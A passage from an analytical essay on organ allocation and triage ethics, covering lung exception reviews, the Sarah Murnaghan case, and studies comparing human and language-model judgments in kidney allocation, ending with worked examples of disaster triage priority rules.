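A hospital that thinks a patient's score is too low can ask for more points. *Revise Lung Review Board Guidelines, Guidance, and Policy for Continuous Distribution* (Swanner, 2022) describes the procedure that OPTN's lung committee proposed. The hospital sends a written clinical justification to nine reviewers from other lung transplant hospitals, who have five days to vote. The majority decides, and the request is approved if the vote is tied or nobody votes. If the reviewers refuse the request, the hospital can appeal to them and then to the committee.

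The reviewers have to judge whether the patient is comparable to others who already have the requested score. For pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), the committee gives clinical thresholds and suggests a score to request. If a patient misses the thresholds but the hospital thinks they are in similar danger, the committee asks for a "detailed narrative" with references to the medical literature.

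A story can therefore affect the ranking at this step, and so can the writer's skill. The agenda of OPTN's *Lung Review Board Subcommittee Closed Session Meeting* (2025) includes a project to develop example narratives. Good examples could help hospitals that write poor requests, but every hospital could also learn from them which phrases persuade reviewers.

In the first year of the new score, reviewers approved 342 of 498 requests, or 69%, according to OPTN (2024). They approved 73% of requests for urgency points, but only two of the 12 for patient access, the category that covers children and former donors. Hospitals with the fewest lung patients sent about 16 requests for every 100 patients, and those with the most sent about nine. A patient's chance of an exception may therefore depend on where they are listed, though the smaller hospitals may have had more unusual patients. OPTN (2023)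 found that the share of requests reviewers refused rose from 17.4% to 32.5% in the first six months.

These figures don't show whether sympathetic details influence the votes, but the procedure itself favours the patient in the file. Swanner explains that the committee approves tied requests because it doesn't want a delay or a split vote to disadvantage a candidate. But extra points help one patient only by moving them ahead of others. Nobody writes a narrative for those other patients, and their hospitals can't appeal against the approval. The effect of the tie rule is probably small, since only 21 of 313 cases under the previous system closed without a majority.

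An exception also does not guarantee a transplant. In the first year, 16 patients with diseases of the lungs' blood vessels died or became too ill for surgery while they waited, and five of them had approved exceptions. Members at a committee meeting heard that the score may not measure urgency accurately in this group (OPTN, 2025). If so, OPTN should correct the formula, which would also help patients like the other 11, who had no exception.

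### Sarah Murnaghan

Sarah Murnaghan was a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. By early summer 2013 she had waited 18 months for a transplant, and her doctors expected her to die within weeks, according to Pediatrics Nationwide's *The End of “Under 12”* (2014). The rules at the time ranked children under 12 by severity of illness and waiting time for lungs from other children. Only their waiting time counted for lungs from adolescents and adults, according to Verdict (2013). In practice this put Sarah at the bottom of the adult list, however ill she became.

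GBH (2013) reported on a congressional hearing at which a Georgia Republican urged the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to save Sarah. He appealed plainly to the rule of rescue, telling her that she had a chance to affect somebody's life "in a singular and specific way". Sebelius replied that there were far too few donors and far too many desperately ill people. She declined to order a change but asked OPTN to review its policy.

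Sarah's parents went to court, and on 5 June Judge Michael Baylson ordered OPTN to rank her with the adults. ABC News reported that OPTN's database then held two records for her, one with a false birthday so that the software would treat her as a 12-year-old. The order covered only Sarah, although 20 children under 12, presumably including her, had been on the lung waiting list on 24 May.

Courthouse News reported that Baylson defended his order by saying that there were legitimate questions about the rule and that he had not dictated whether Sarah should get a transplant. His first point is a better argument than the congressman's, but it applies equally to every other child under 12 who needed adult lungs.

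*US transplant group makes it easier for children to get lungs* (McCarthy, 2013) describes a public furor over Sarah and Javier Acosta, an 11-year-old boy in New York. OPTN's executive committee met after this, on 10 June. Relias Media's *Ethics of judicial intervention in transplant decisions* explains that the committee declined to give all children the same advantage but allowed hospitals to request exceptions for individual children. Sarah's parents applied the next day. *Girl, 10, Wins Court Battle, Gets Lung Transplant* (Lupkin, 2013) reported that on 12 June she was recovering from a transplant of an adult's lungs.

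Those lungs failed, and Sarah needed a second set. ABC News reported that five years later she was 16 and thriving. OPTN made the exception route permanent in 2014.

NBC News' *Lung Transplant Rule That Saved Sarah is Final* reported what happened to at least 11 other children who sought the exception in its first year. Six received transplants, three died waiting and two left the list, one because they were too ill. Five of the six transplants used lungs from donors aged 11 or younger, which these children could already compete for based on severity. The sixth used an adolescent's lungs. So the exception probably enabled at most one of these transplants.

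#### Who went without

No public account identifies anyone who lost an offer because of Sarah's new ranking. Courthouse News reported that it was unclear at the time whether she had reached the top of the adult list or the donor had designated the lungs for her. American rules allow a donor's family to name a recipient, which is called directed donation. Publicity makes a patient more likely to benefit from this, because a family can name only someone they have heard of.

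If Sarah got her first lungs through the waiting list, the patient who would otherwise have received them had to wait longer. That patient may have received another offer within days or may have died. The two sets of lungs Sarah received could have gone to two other people. Anyone who lost their place was also a real patient, with a record in the same database, but in the public argument they were only a statistical victim.

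Applying the previous section's test to Sarah's case means setting aside her name and the press coverage, which leaves a ten-year-old whose severity didn't count on the adult list because of her age. That is a reason to reconsider the rule for all children, but not to put one of them ahead of the rest. Publicity brought a questionable rule to OPTN's attention quickly, but it was a poor way to choose which child should benefit.

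Under the present score, a child under 12, like Sarah, gets at most 1.8 points for urgency without an exception, plus 18.9 for being under 18, or 20.7 in total. An adult with two weeks to live gets 20.8 points for urgency. The age points roughly make up for the urgency points that a dying child doesn't get. But children in much less danger get the age points too, so a hospital may still need an exception for a child who can't wait.

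### More than one life per organ

Each organ goes to one person, but some candidates would gain more life from it than others. The lung score reflects this only up to five years of expected survival after a transplant, with each year adding 4.7 points. A teenager who could live another 30 years therefore gets no more points for survival than a 60-year-old who could live another five. Candidates under 18 get extra points, worth as much as four more years of survival, which partly makes up for this.

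Combined lung and liver transplants rose from 12 in the last year of the old lung score to 23 in the first year of the new one. One committee member suggested that hospitals that already did these operations were doing more of them. Each combined transplant uses organs that could have gone to two people, but the lung score has no component for this, so a patient who also needs a liver gets the same lung points as an otherwise identical patient who doesn't.

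That is a form of scope insensitivity, but counting organs would not correct it. The two people who might have received the organs separately may be able to wait, while the person who needs both may not. A proper comparison would estimate the survival of all three patients under each choice.

Surgeons can divide some livers, usually giving the smaller part to a child and the larger part to an adult. Suppose an adult has a 90% chance of surviving with a whole liver and an 86% chance with part of one, while a child has an 85% chance with the other part and a 70% chance if they wait for another liver. Splitting the liver raises the expected number of survivors from 1.60 to 1.71. This is worth doing, but the gain is 0.11 lives, much less than the one extra life people might assume if they heard that the liver would save two patients instead of one. Splitting may also free a later liver for somebody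 else.

The adult bears the extra risk, and may be the patient at the top of the list. A surgeon who thinks only of that patient has a reason to refuse the split, even if they would support splitting as a policy. Redelmeier and Tversky found a similar inconsistency between physicians' decisions about individual patients and their decisions about groups.

### Coby Howard and the 1,500 women

Numbers mattered much more in 1987, when Oregon chose between 34 transplants and programmes that included prenatal care for 1,500 women. Infant mortality gives a rough idea of how many deaths the prenatal care could have prevented. About ten in every 1,000 American babies then died before their first birthday, so 1,500 pregnancies would lead to about 15 infant deaths, and perhaps more among women on low incomes.

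Prenatal care for these women would therefore have had to prevent roughly half of the expected infant deaths to match the seven or so lives that the transplants would have saved at the lower estimate of Coby's odds. The money also paid for three other programmes, and prenatal care has benefits besides preventing deaths, so Oregon may still have chosen well. But an advisor that tried to correct for scope insensitivity by comparing 1,500 with 34 would replace one mistake with another. Sources also differ on the number of women. Four years later, the Los Angeles Times (1991) put it at more than 1,200.

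The list of known patients was also incomplete. Between changing its policy and the end of 1987, Oregon refused transplants to four people besides Coby. Coby's mother gave the money raised for him to Twila Bozeman, a 21-year-old with Hodgkin's disease, the Los Angeles Times reported. Bozeman had never applied to the state because she knew it would refuse. A count of refusals leaves out people like her, and an advisor that relied on applications would too.

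### What AI does now

In American lung allocation, software predicts survival and ranks patients. Its predictions come from statistical models with published coefficients, so a hospital can check the calculation by hand. When OPTN was designing the lung allocation score, researchers at MIT used machine learning to predict how different weights would affect patients. Since 2023, American surgeons deciding whether to accept a kidney offer have had a separate tool that estimates how long the patient might wait for a better kidney and how likely they are to die in the meantime.

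People still make the decisions before and after the ranking. Doctors choose which patients to list, enter their test results and accept or decline offers on their behalf. Other doctors vote on exceptions. Staff at the organisations that recover organs sometimes offer them out of order, which became more common after the new lung score took effect.

OPTN's procedures don't assign any of this work to a language model. The most natural use for one would be in exception requests, which are written in prose. A doctor could already use a chatbot to draft the narrative, and a reviewer could use one to summarise it. The committee wrote the review board's procedure in 2022, before either practice was common.

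### An exception request under each policy

Suppose the hospital of the 69-year-old in the table argues that the score understates the danger and asks for an urgency rating of 60% instead of 14%. Approval would raise the patient's total from 40.7 to 51.6. In its letter, the hospital includes new test results but also mentions that the patient once gave a kidney to a sister and is raising a grandson.

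An advisor that reproduces human judgments would predict how the nine reviewers would vote, which could tell the hospital whether the request was likely to succeed. But if details like the grandson had swayed reviewers in similar cases, the advisor would copy that response. It might also copy a reviewer's mistake of rewarding the kidney donation again, when the score already gives 4.7 points for it. High accuracy would be weak evidence that such an advisor understood the requests, because predicting approval every time would have been correct for about 73% of urgency requests in the first year.

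An advisor that corrects for the bias would set aside the grandson and the donation and assess the clinical evidence. A rating of 60% corresponds to about 55 days of expected survival without a transplant, compared with 200 days in the patient's current score. The advisor would judge whether the new results make 55 days plausible, which is close to the comparison OPTN already asks its reviewers to make. The main risk is that the advisor discards medical evidence along with the story. For example, the letter might mention that the patient can no longer lift the grandson, which is a sign of physical decline.

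An advisor that flags the bias would leave the vote to the reviewers. It would show them how many patients have scores between 40.7 and 51.6 and so might lose their place, and how many of those patients have less than 55 days to live. It would also tell them whether its estimate changes when it removes the family details. In Sarah Murnaghan's case, the most useful warning would have been that the same age rule applied to every other child under 12 on the list.

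## Training an advisor to reproduce human judgments

The main argument for training an advisor to reproduce human judgments is democratic. A rule about who gets a kidney depends on value judgments that people disagree about, such as how much a patient's age should count. Patients, donors and taxpayers have a better claim to settle that disagreement than an unelected software designer. If the public gives extra weight to a patient in immediate danger, a designer who removes that weight replaces the public's values with their own.

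Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) write in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that a committee usually sets priorities in kidney programmes, in an opaque and ad hoc way. A designer could instead program an ethical theory into the software, but ethicists defend many theories, and it is hard to justify insisting on one. Freedman and colleagues therefore tried to learn the priorities from ordinary people's choices.

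However, people don't endorse everything they do. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments often show racial and gender bias, which people reject and would want a machine to avoid. The democratic argument supports copying people's choices only where those choices express values they would defend.

### From choices to weights

In a kidney exchange, each patient arrives with a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, and software looks for swaps between these pairs. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, but several sets of swaps may reach that number. For example, if one pair could swap with either of two others, one of the two must wait. Freedman and colleagues used the public's priorities to break such ties.

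The researchers began by asking 100 people which patient attributes a kidney policy ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. Age came up most often as something to consider, with 80 mentions, though the instructions had used age as an example. Behaviour that affects health came second and general health third. The researchers gave each of these three attributes two values, which makes eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then each chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

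The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each patient i a score p_i and assumes that

probability of choosing i over j = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Suppose 100 people compare patients A, B and C two at a time. A beats B by 63 votes to 37 and C by 72 to 28, and B beats C by 58 to 42. If A's score is set to 1, the scores that fit best are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. They predict 64, 71 and 59 votes for the winners of the three comparisons. The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable scores can't exactly match these three results. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling all of them wouldn't change the predictions.

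These are the scores that Freedman and colleagues estimated from the real choices.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
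| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

In simulations of five years of matching, the software without priorities found a kidney for about 62% of patients of every type. When the scores were used to break ties, the overall rate stayed the same, but patients at the top of the table got a kidney nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Most of the difference was among patients whose blood types make a swap hard to find.

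The scores measure how consistently people prefer one patient to another, not how much more they value that patient's life. The top score is 361 times the bottom one, so software that added up scores would save one young, healthy, light drinker rather than 360 patients of the lowest-scoring type, although nobody in the survey had expressed that preference. Freedman and colleagues avoided this by never letting patients' attributes reduce the number of transplants, because their respondents had never compared groups of different sizes. The designers themselves chose the rule that more transplants always come first, so the public had no say in how much numbers should count.

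### How a bias becomes a weight

The model can also score separate features of a patient. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, write this version as

ln(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = sum over features of β × (A's value − B's value)

Each β is the weight of one feature. Suppose the survey had included photographs, and that people shown two otherwise identical patients chose the one with a photograph 60 times out of 100. The weight of a photograph would be ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Suppose also that when one patient stood to gain ten more years of life than the other, people chose that patient 73 times out of 100. The weight of each year would be ln(73/27) / 10, or about 0.10. A photograph would then be worth about four years of life, so the advisor would choose a patient with a photograph over a patient without one who stood to gain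 three more years.

Ranking makes the bias worse. In the survey, respondents chose the patient without a photograph 40 times out of 100. An advisor that ranks by score would put that patient second every time, turning a mild tendency in people into a fixed rule. When Freedman and colleagues replaced their scores with evenly spaced ones between 0.993 and 1, the simulated matches hardly changed. The order of the patients mattered much more than the gaps between their scores, so even a tiny weight for a photograph could decide every tie.

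The obvious remedy is to leave photographs out of the survey and the formula. Freedman and colleagues recommend including only features that most people consider relevant, but admit that subtler biases can still get in. Their results may include one. Heavy drinking cut a young patient's score to 0.10, while skin cancer in remission cut it only to 0.24. Some respondents may have thought that a drinker would damage the new kidney, and others may have wanted to punish the drinking. The weight combines both motives, though an official might accept only the first as a reason.

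Pooling also hides disagreement. A patient whom everyone chooses 60% of the time gets the same score as one whom 60% of people always choose and 40% never choose. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that the original method estimates a single set of scores for all respondents, and proposes a different way to combine their views.

### Unstable answers and coin tosses

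People also often answer the same case differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answer on cases where nearly everyone agreed, but on cases that divided people, they departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time.

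The later study by Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people through three to five sessions and found rates of 6% to 20%. The researchers also trained a small model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people who were stable in both. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and they may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. An advisor should ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow those that reflect what matters to the person, but it can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

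Pooling judgments from hundreds of people reduces the effect of random inconsistency, because individual errors partly cancel out. It doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. If most people lean towards the patient with the sadder story, a larger survey will only measure that bias more precisely.

Forcing people to choose can create preferences that they don't otherwise express. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 pairs of patients and let one group toss a coin instead of choosing, which it did in 30% of cases. In one case, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that split would give the patient a score nine times as high as the other's. Of the 62 people who could toss a coin, 35 did, and only 22 picked that patient.

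Treating each toss as half a vote for each patient doesn't solve the problem. Across all the cases, the more popular patients got 83% of the votes when people had to choose. When people could toss a coin instead, those patients got 77% if each toss counted as half a vote each, and 89% if tosses didn't count. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for the tosses, such as that people toss a coin when the patients are too similar or when both seem deserving. No single explanation fitted everybody.

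They also describe a choice between two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather toss a coin if they can. An advisor trained on the forced choices would learn to penalise a single extra drink a week. The same could happen with a name or a photograph, because someone who has to choose between two equal patients may use a detail that they would never defend as a reason.

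For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Four changed an opinion while explaining it, two of them after being asked why a patient's dependents mattered. Six were unsure of their decisions. A survey that records only final choices would miss these changes and doubts.

### What language models choose

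A designer could also start with a language model, which has already learned many human judgments from its training text. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with the people in the earlier kidney studies. Like most people, the models favoured the younger patient when only age differed and the lighter drinker when only drinking differed. They agreed with people less reliably about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them.

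Larger differences appeared when the features conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but would choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. These models matched people on which features count in a patient's favour, but they didn't trade one feature against another as people do.

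The models were also much more uniform than people, who chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin toss, the models rarely chose it, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the others.

A model that matched the spread of human answers would not necessarily be a better advisor. If 70% of the public favours one patient, an advisor that recommends that patient in 70% of runs would give different advice on identical files. The official needs to know that the public is divided, but a table of percentages would show this without making anyone's treatment depend on which run the official saw.

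#### What fine-tuning repaired

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' second survey. They then tested the models on the other ten choices each person had made. The table shows the percentage of test choices that each model predicted correctly. It includes a decision tree, a simple program that asks a series of yes-or-no questions.

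| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted forced choices only slightly better than chance. Afterwards, the best of them did about as well as the decision tree. An agency that wants to copy choices based on three numbers therefore gains little from a language model, and a decision tree is much easier to inspect.

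The remaining errors are less serious than they look, because people disagree and the models had no information about who made each choice. In the first coin-toss study, always predicting the majority's choice would have been correct for only 83% of the forced choices. If people disagreed about as much in the second survey, 77% accuracy is close to the best a single set of priorities could achieve.

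Fine-tuning also brought the models' treatment of drinking and dependents closer to people's. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did. Dickerson and colleagues count the change as better alignment, which is correct if the aim is to predict the public. But forced choices like these exaggerate small differences in drinking, so part of what the models learned may be a penalty that most people wouldn't apply if they could flip a coin instead.

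None of the four models tossed the coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but they had learned little about when people toss. More than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed. Random tossing would produce similar figures. If people toss in 30% of cases, about 70% of a random model's tosses will come in cases where the person made a choice.

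### Blame without a penalty

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce reported a different kind of disagreement. They tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on cases adapted from earlier research on people. In each case, two patients need the same kidney, and one has smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs. Models and people gave almost the same average rating for how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5.

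People and models disagreed about whether a patient's harmful habit should affect who got the kidney. Among people, 67.6% gave it to the patient without the habit, 3.2% gave it to the other patient, and the rest left the choice to chance. Most models left it to chance nearly every time. Models picked the patient without the habit in 9.4% of cases with reasoning switched on and 24.7% with reasoning switched off. They also rated a decision based on the habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

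The models' willingness to randomise seems to contradict the earlier finding that models avoid coin tosses. Hosseini and colleagues tried other wordings, including "flip a coin", and got the same result. They attribute the difference to the cases. Here the two patients were otherwise identical and their behaviour had equal medical effects, so only blame could separate them. In the earlier cases, the models could base a choice on a patient's age or number of dependents.

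This departure from human judgment is a fault if a hospital wants the advisor to predict the public's answer, but a hospital that wants a defensible ranking might prefer the models' answer. Choosing the blameless patient would save no more life in these cases, so it could only serve to reward one patient or penalise the other. The American lung score described earlier has no component for blame either, so on this point the models are closer to an official rule than the surveyed public is.

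The people's answers partly support the models. Two-thirds of the people based the decision on the habit, but their average unfairness rating was 3.9, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so their choices suggest a much firmer principle than their ratings do. The models also rated patients as less responsible when the patients had no way to learn about the health risk, while people's answers barely changed. Many people would accept on reflection that a patient's chance to learn about the risk should matter.

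But the democratic argument also applies to the models. Hosseini and colleagues think that training which penalises answers that seem biased may partly explain the preference for chance. If so, a company's training decisions have settled a disputed moral question for every hospital that uses the model. They describe the gap without endorsing either side, and note the lack of consensus on whether a patient's behaviour should count. Refusing to penalise a smoker is a reasonable policy, but a public body should adopt it openly. An official who sees the advisor call a patient responsible may also wrongly assume that the ranking reflects that judgment.

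### Names, stories and numbers

Every choice in these studies was between one patient and another, both equally identified. The studies didn't test whether a name, a photograph or a life story changes who gets the kidney, and they didn't vary how many patients a choice would save. In the formula from the first section, each side is worth k × 1^α, so k and α cancel out. A designer therefore can't estimate the identification premium k or the scope exponent α from such choices, however many are collected.

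A simple formula trained on these choices can't respond to a photograph because it doesn't take one as input. A fine-tuned language model can read the whole file. Training on bare lists of features wouldn't teach it how to treat stories, so it might respond to them as it did before. An agency therefore can't treat accurate predictions of kidney choices as evidence that the model will ignore a touching letter or correctly account for the number of patients a budget affects.

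The nearest evidence about numbers comes from the interviews, where three of the 20 people treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter, so a parent of two had no stronger claim than a parent of one. This amounts to an exponent of zero on the number of dependents. One of them described the feature as "more binary than necessarily thinking about number of dependents", yet the other two had also said they would favour patients whose transplant would benefit more people. Keswani and colleagues criticise simple weighted sums for missing thresholds like this one. A more flexible model would predict these people's judgments better, but only by reproducing their insensitivity to numbers more closely.

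Learning k and α would require a new survey in which people chose between one identified patient and various numbers of statistical ones. The designer would have to decide how to present the choices, and that decision would determine which of the public's values the advisor copied. An advisor trained on judgments of one programme at a time would learn psychophysical numbing, while one trained on side-by-side comparisons might not, because such comparisons can remove that bias. Under the democratic argument, training on human judgments was supposed to take this kind of power away from designers.

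The large replications found little or no preference for named victims on average, so an advisor that gave a named patient twice the weight of an unnamed one would reproduce the results of a few famous experiments rather than the public's judgments.

Asking people which features should count, as Freedman and colleagues did in their first survey, fits the democratic argument better than copying their choices. Some interviewees wanted the AI to separate their principles from their choices in this way. Three of them hoped that an AI could be more objective than they were where they felt biased, for example in valuing dependents because they were parents themselves. Others worried that an AI would lack empathy, and most wanted humans to keep substantial oversight.

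## Disaster and emergency triage

On an ordinary day, emergency departments treat the sickest patients first. A common American scale, the Emergency Severity Index, runs from level 1, for patients who need help immediately, to level 5, for those who can safely wait. Nearly everyone is eventually treated, so spending an hour on one very sick patient rarely leads to another patient's death.

In a mass-casualty incident, there are more patients than the available staff and equipment can treat. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* describes how the aim shifts from the best possible care for each patient to the best possible treatment for the greatest number. Treating the sickest patient first can then be a mistake, because that patient may be beyond saving or may need time that would save several others.

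Triage errors also do more harm in a disaster, when both over-triage and under-triage can kill. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, and under-triage means rating them as less urgent. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* explains that over-triage overwhelms hospitals, while under-triage delays care for the sickest patients.

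### How SALT sorts casualties

SALT is a widely taught American protocol whose name stands for sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport. *Development and validation of SALT Triage method* describes the first steps. Responders tell everyone who can walk to go to a certain place, then ask the rest to wave. They first examine those who do neither or who have an obvious threat to life.

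Responders then give only quick treatments that may save a life. They open the airway, stop heavy bleeding, inject an antidote, or use a needle to release air trapped in the chest. Next they check the patient's breathing, pulse and consciousness, and attach a coloured tag. The order of priority below comes from *Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation for Mass Casualty Incident Triage* (2026).

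| Tag | Patient | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Red | In critical condition, but treatment can probably save them | 1 |
| Yellow | Needs treatment but can wait | 2 |
| Grey | Alive, but unlikely to survive with the resources available | 3 |
| Green | Minor injuries or none | 4 |
| Black | Dead | 5 |

The grey tag depends on both the patient's injuries and the help available. Someone with severe burns might get a red tag after a car crash but a grey one after an explosion with 80 casualties. Responders can change the tag if more help arrives.

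START, an older and simpler protocol, sorts patients into four categories by breathing, circulation and mental state. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) tests language models on a version of START in which a single black category covers both the dead and patients unlikely to survive, who get only pain relief and comfort. One example is a 42-year-old man who has stopped breathing and has only a faint, failing pulse.

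Neither protocol uses a patient's name or life story. But people don't always apply them correctly. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* reports that ambulance, police and fire crews using a newer British protocol in simulated incidents sorted 80% of casualties correctly, over-triaged 13% and under-triaged 6%.

### One patient or four

A tag also doesn't record how long a patient's treatment will take. Suppose one team has 60 minutes before help arrives and five patients with red tags. Treating one of them would take the full hour and raise that patient's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Treating each of the other four would take 15 minutes and raise that patient's chance by 40 points.

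Treating the one patient saves 0.5 lives on average, and treating the four saves 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. If the four patients' outcomes are independent, the team has a 52% chance of saving at least two of them, slightly higher than its 50% chance of saving the one patient.

A score that rates patients one at a time would put the single patient first, because a gain of 50 points is more than 40. A score based only on urgency might rate all five equally. To get the right answer, an advisor has to divide each patient's gain by the time required, which gives 0.8 points a minute for the single patient and 2.7 for each of the others.

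In real disasters nobody knows the odds this precisely, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. Treating the single patient would save more lives only if the gain for each of the four fell below 12.5 points. Waiting may also harm the four. If every 15 minutes of delay cut a patient's gain by 10 points, their gains would be 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, and treating all four would still save twice as many lives as treating the single patient.

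The team may still choose the single patient, especially if it is already treating that patient. In the formula from the first section, the team prefers that patient when 0.5 × k is greater than 0.4 × 4^α. If the team values lives in proportion to their number (α = 1), it must value that patient more than 3.2 times as much as each of the others. If α is 0.32, as in the judgments of war deaths, about 1.25 times as much is enough.

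Staying with a patient can also be the right decision. Suppose the patient benefits only if the team finishes the treatment. If the treatment needs another 30 minutes, the team could use that time to treat two other patients and save an expected 0.8 lives instead of 0.5. If it needs another 20 minutes, the team could treat only one of the others in that time, so it should finish. An advisor therefore needs to know how much of the treatment remains, and a general rule for or against switching patients would sometimes be wrong.

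### What clinicians and the public choose

Some clinicians put the patient in front of them ahead of a larger benefit to others. In *Rule of rescue or the good of the many*, Kohn and colleagues (2011) asked intensive care doctors and nurses across the United States who should get their last bed. One candidate was gravely ill with little chance of survival. The other was dead or dying, but intensive care could preserve their organs for transplants.

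HealthDay's *'Rule of Rescue' Trumps Societal Benefits in ICU* reported that more than a third of the clinicians were willing to give up a benefit to others to help a gravely ill patient. The size of that benefit had little effect on their choices. Penn Medicine reported that the most common reason for choosing the gravely ill patient was a strong obligation to identifiable living patients, cited by 65% of doctors and 75% of nurses.

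This is closer to real rationing than a $5 gift to charity, and it suggests that both biases can affect professionals. But the comparison doesn't isolate either bias, because many people object to using a dying person's care to benefit others, however many it would save. Only 31% of the doctors replied, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest.

Individual victims influence people less when decisions are planned at a distance. *Variations in stakeholders' priorities and views on randomisation and funding decisions* reports on discussions of a possible trial of specialist care for cardiac arrest outside hospital. Most groups found it hard to accept that experts might stand by while a particular person's life was in danger. They preferred to randomise whole groups of patients, which meant no individual in danger was denied help by a draw.

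Members of the public also count lives readily when they see the options together. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) asked 109 people to make a series of choices between two newborn babies who needed the same bed. When one baby had a 60% chance of survival and the other 20%, 93% chose the baby with the better odds. When the chances were 51% and 49%, only 53% did. In a separate question about drowning people, 88 of 90 respondents chose to save five rather than one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin.

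These respondents had never met either baby and weren't already caring for one, so the survey doesn't show that they would leave one patient to treat four others. It does suggest that a triage team is more likely to count properly if somebody sets out the alternatives before treatment starts.

### When need competes with survival

Saving the most people can mean passing over the person in greatest need. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, analyse this conflict using an example in which two patients need the same ventilator. It would double either patient's chance of survival, from 10% to 20% for the frail patient and from 50% to 100% for the stronger one.

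A rule that maximises expected survivors gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, who gains more from it, while a rule based only on who is worst off gives it to the frail patient. Economists call the second rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Ordinary care tends to prioritise the worst off, but many hospitals' crisis rules prioritise survival. New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines for a flu pandemic, for example, were designed to save the most lives.

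Deciding when to switch rules is hard because each rule can produce a situation in which the other should apply. Suppose the survival rule applies when society's welfare is below 0.4, the Rawlsian rule applies otherwise, and each rule has its own measure of welfare. Following the survival rule means treating the stronger patient, which makes the average chance of survival 0.55. That is above the threshold, so the Rawlsian rule should apply. But following the Rawlsian rule means treating the frail patient, whose chance of survival is then 0.2, which is low enough for the survival rule to apply again.

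Echenique and colleagues avoid this contradiction by letting concern for the worst off grow gradually with welfare, v. In their simplest version,

v = (1 − v) × average chance of survival + v × lowest chance of survival

This rearranges to v = average / (1 + average − lowest), and the planner chooses the option with the higher v.

Suppose 100 patients need ventilators, 18 of them frail, with the same odds as before. The rule gives priority to the frail patients if there are 60 ventilators, but to the stronger patients if there are only 30. Putting the frail first leads to an average of 7.2 more deaths in both cases, so the rule allows these extra deaths when ventilators are fairly plentiful but not when they are scarce.

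Echenique and colleagues argue that inequality is tolerable when survival requires it, but not in times of abundance. Others may think that seven deaths matter equally in both cases. The mathematics doesn't settle this, and the paper also models the opposite policy, in which concern for the worst off grows as conditions get worse. Early in a pandemic, for example, a government might vaccinate the most vulnerable first.

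Another weakness of the simple version is that it counts only the lowest chance of survival, not how many patients have it. If there are 60 frail patients and 59 ventilators, treating 59 of them leaves one patient with a 10% chance. The lowest chance hasn't changed, so the rule gives no credit for helping the other 59. In effect, the weight it gives to need doesn't grow with the number of people in need, which means its scope exponent is zero.

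Differences in need can reverse the answer in the 60-minute example. Suppose the single patient has a 10% chance of surviving without treatment, and each of the other four has a 50% chance.

| Choice | Expected survivors out of five | Lowest chance | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the one patient | 2.6 | 50% | 0.51 |
| Treat the four | 3.7 | 10% | 0.45 |

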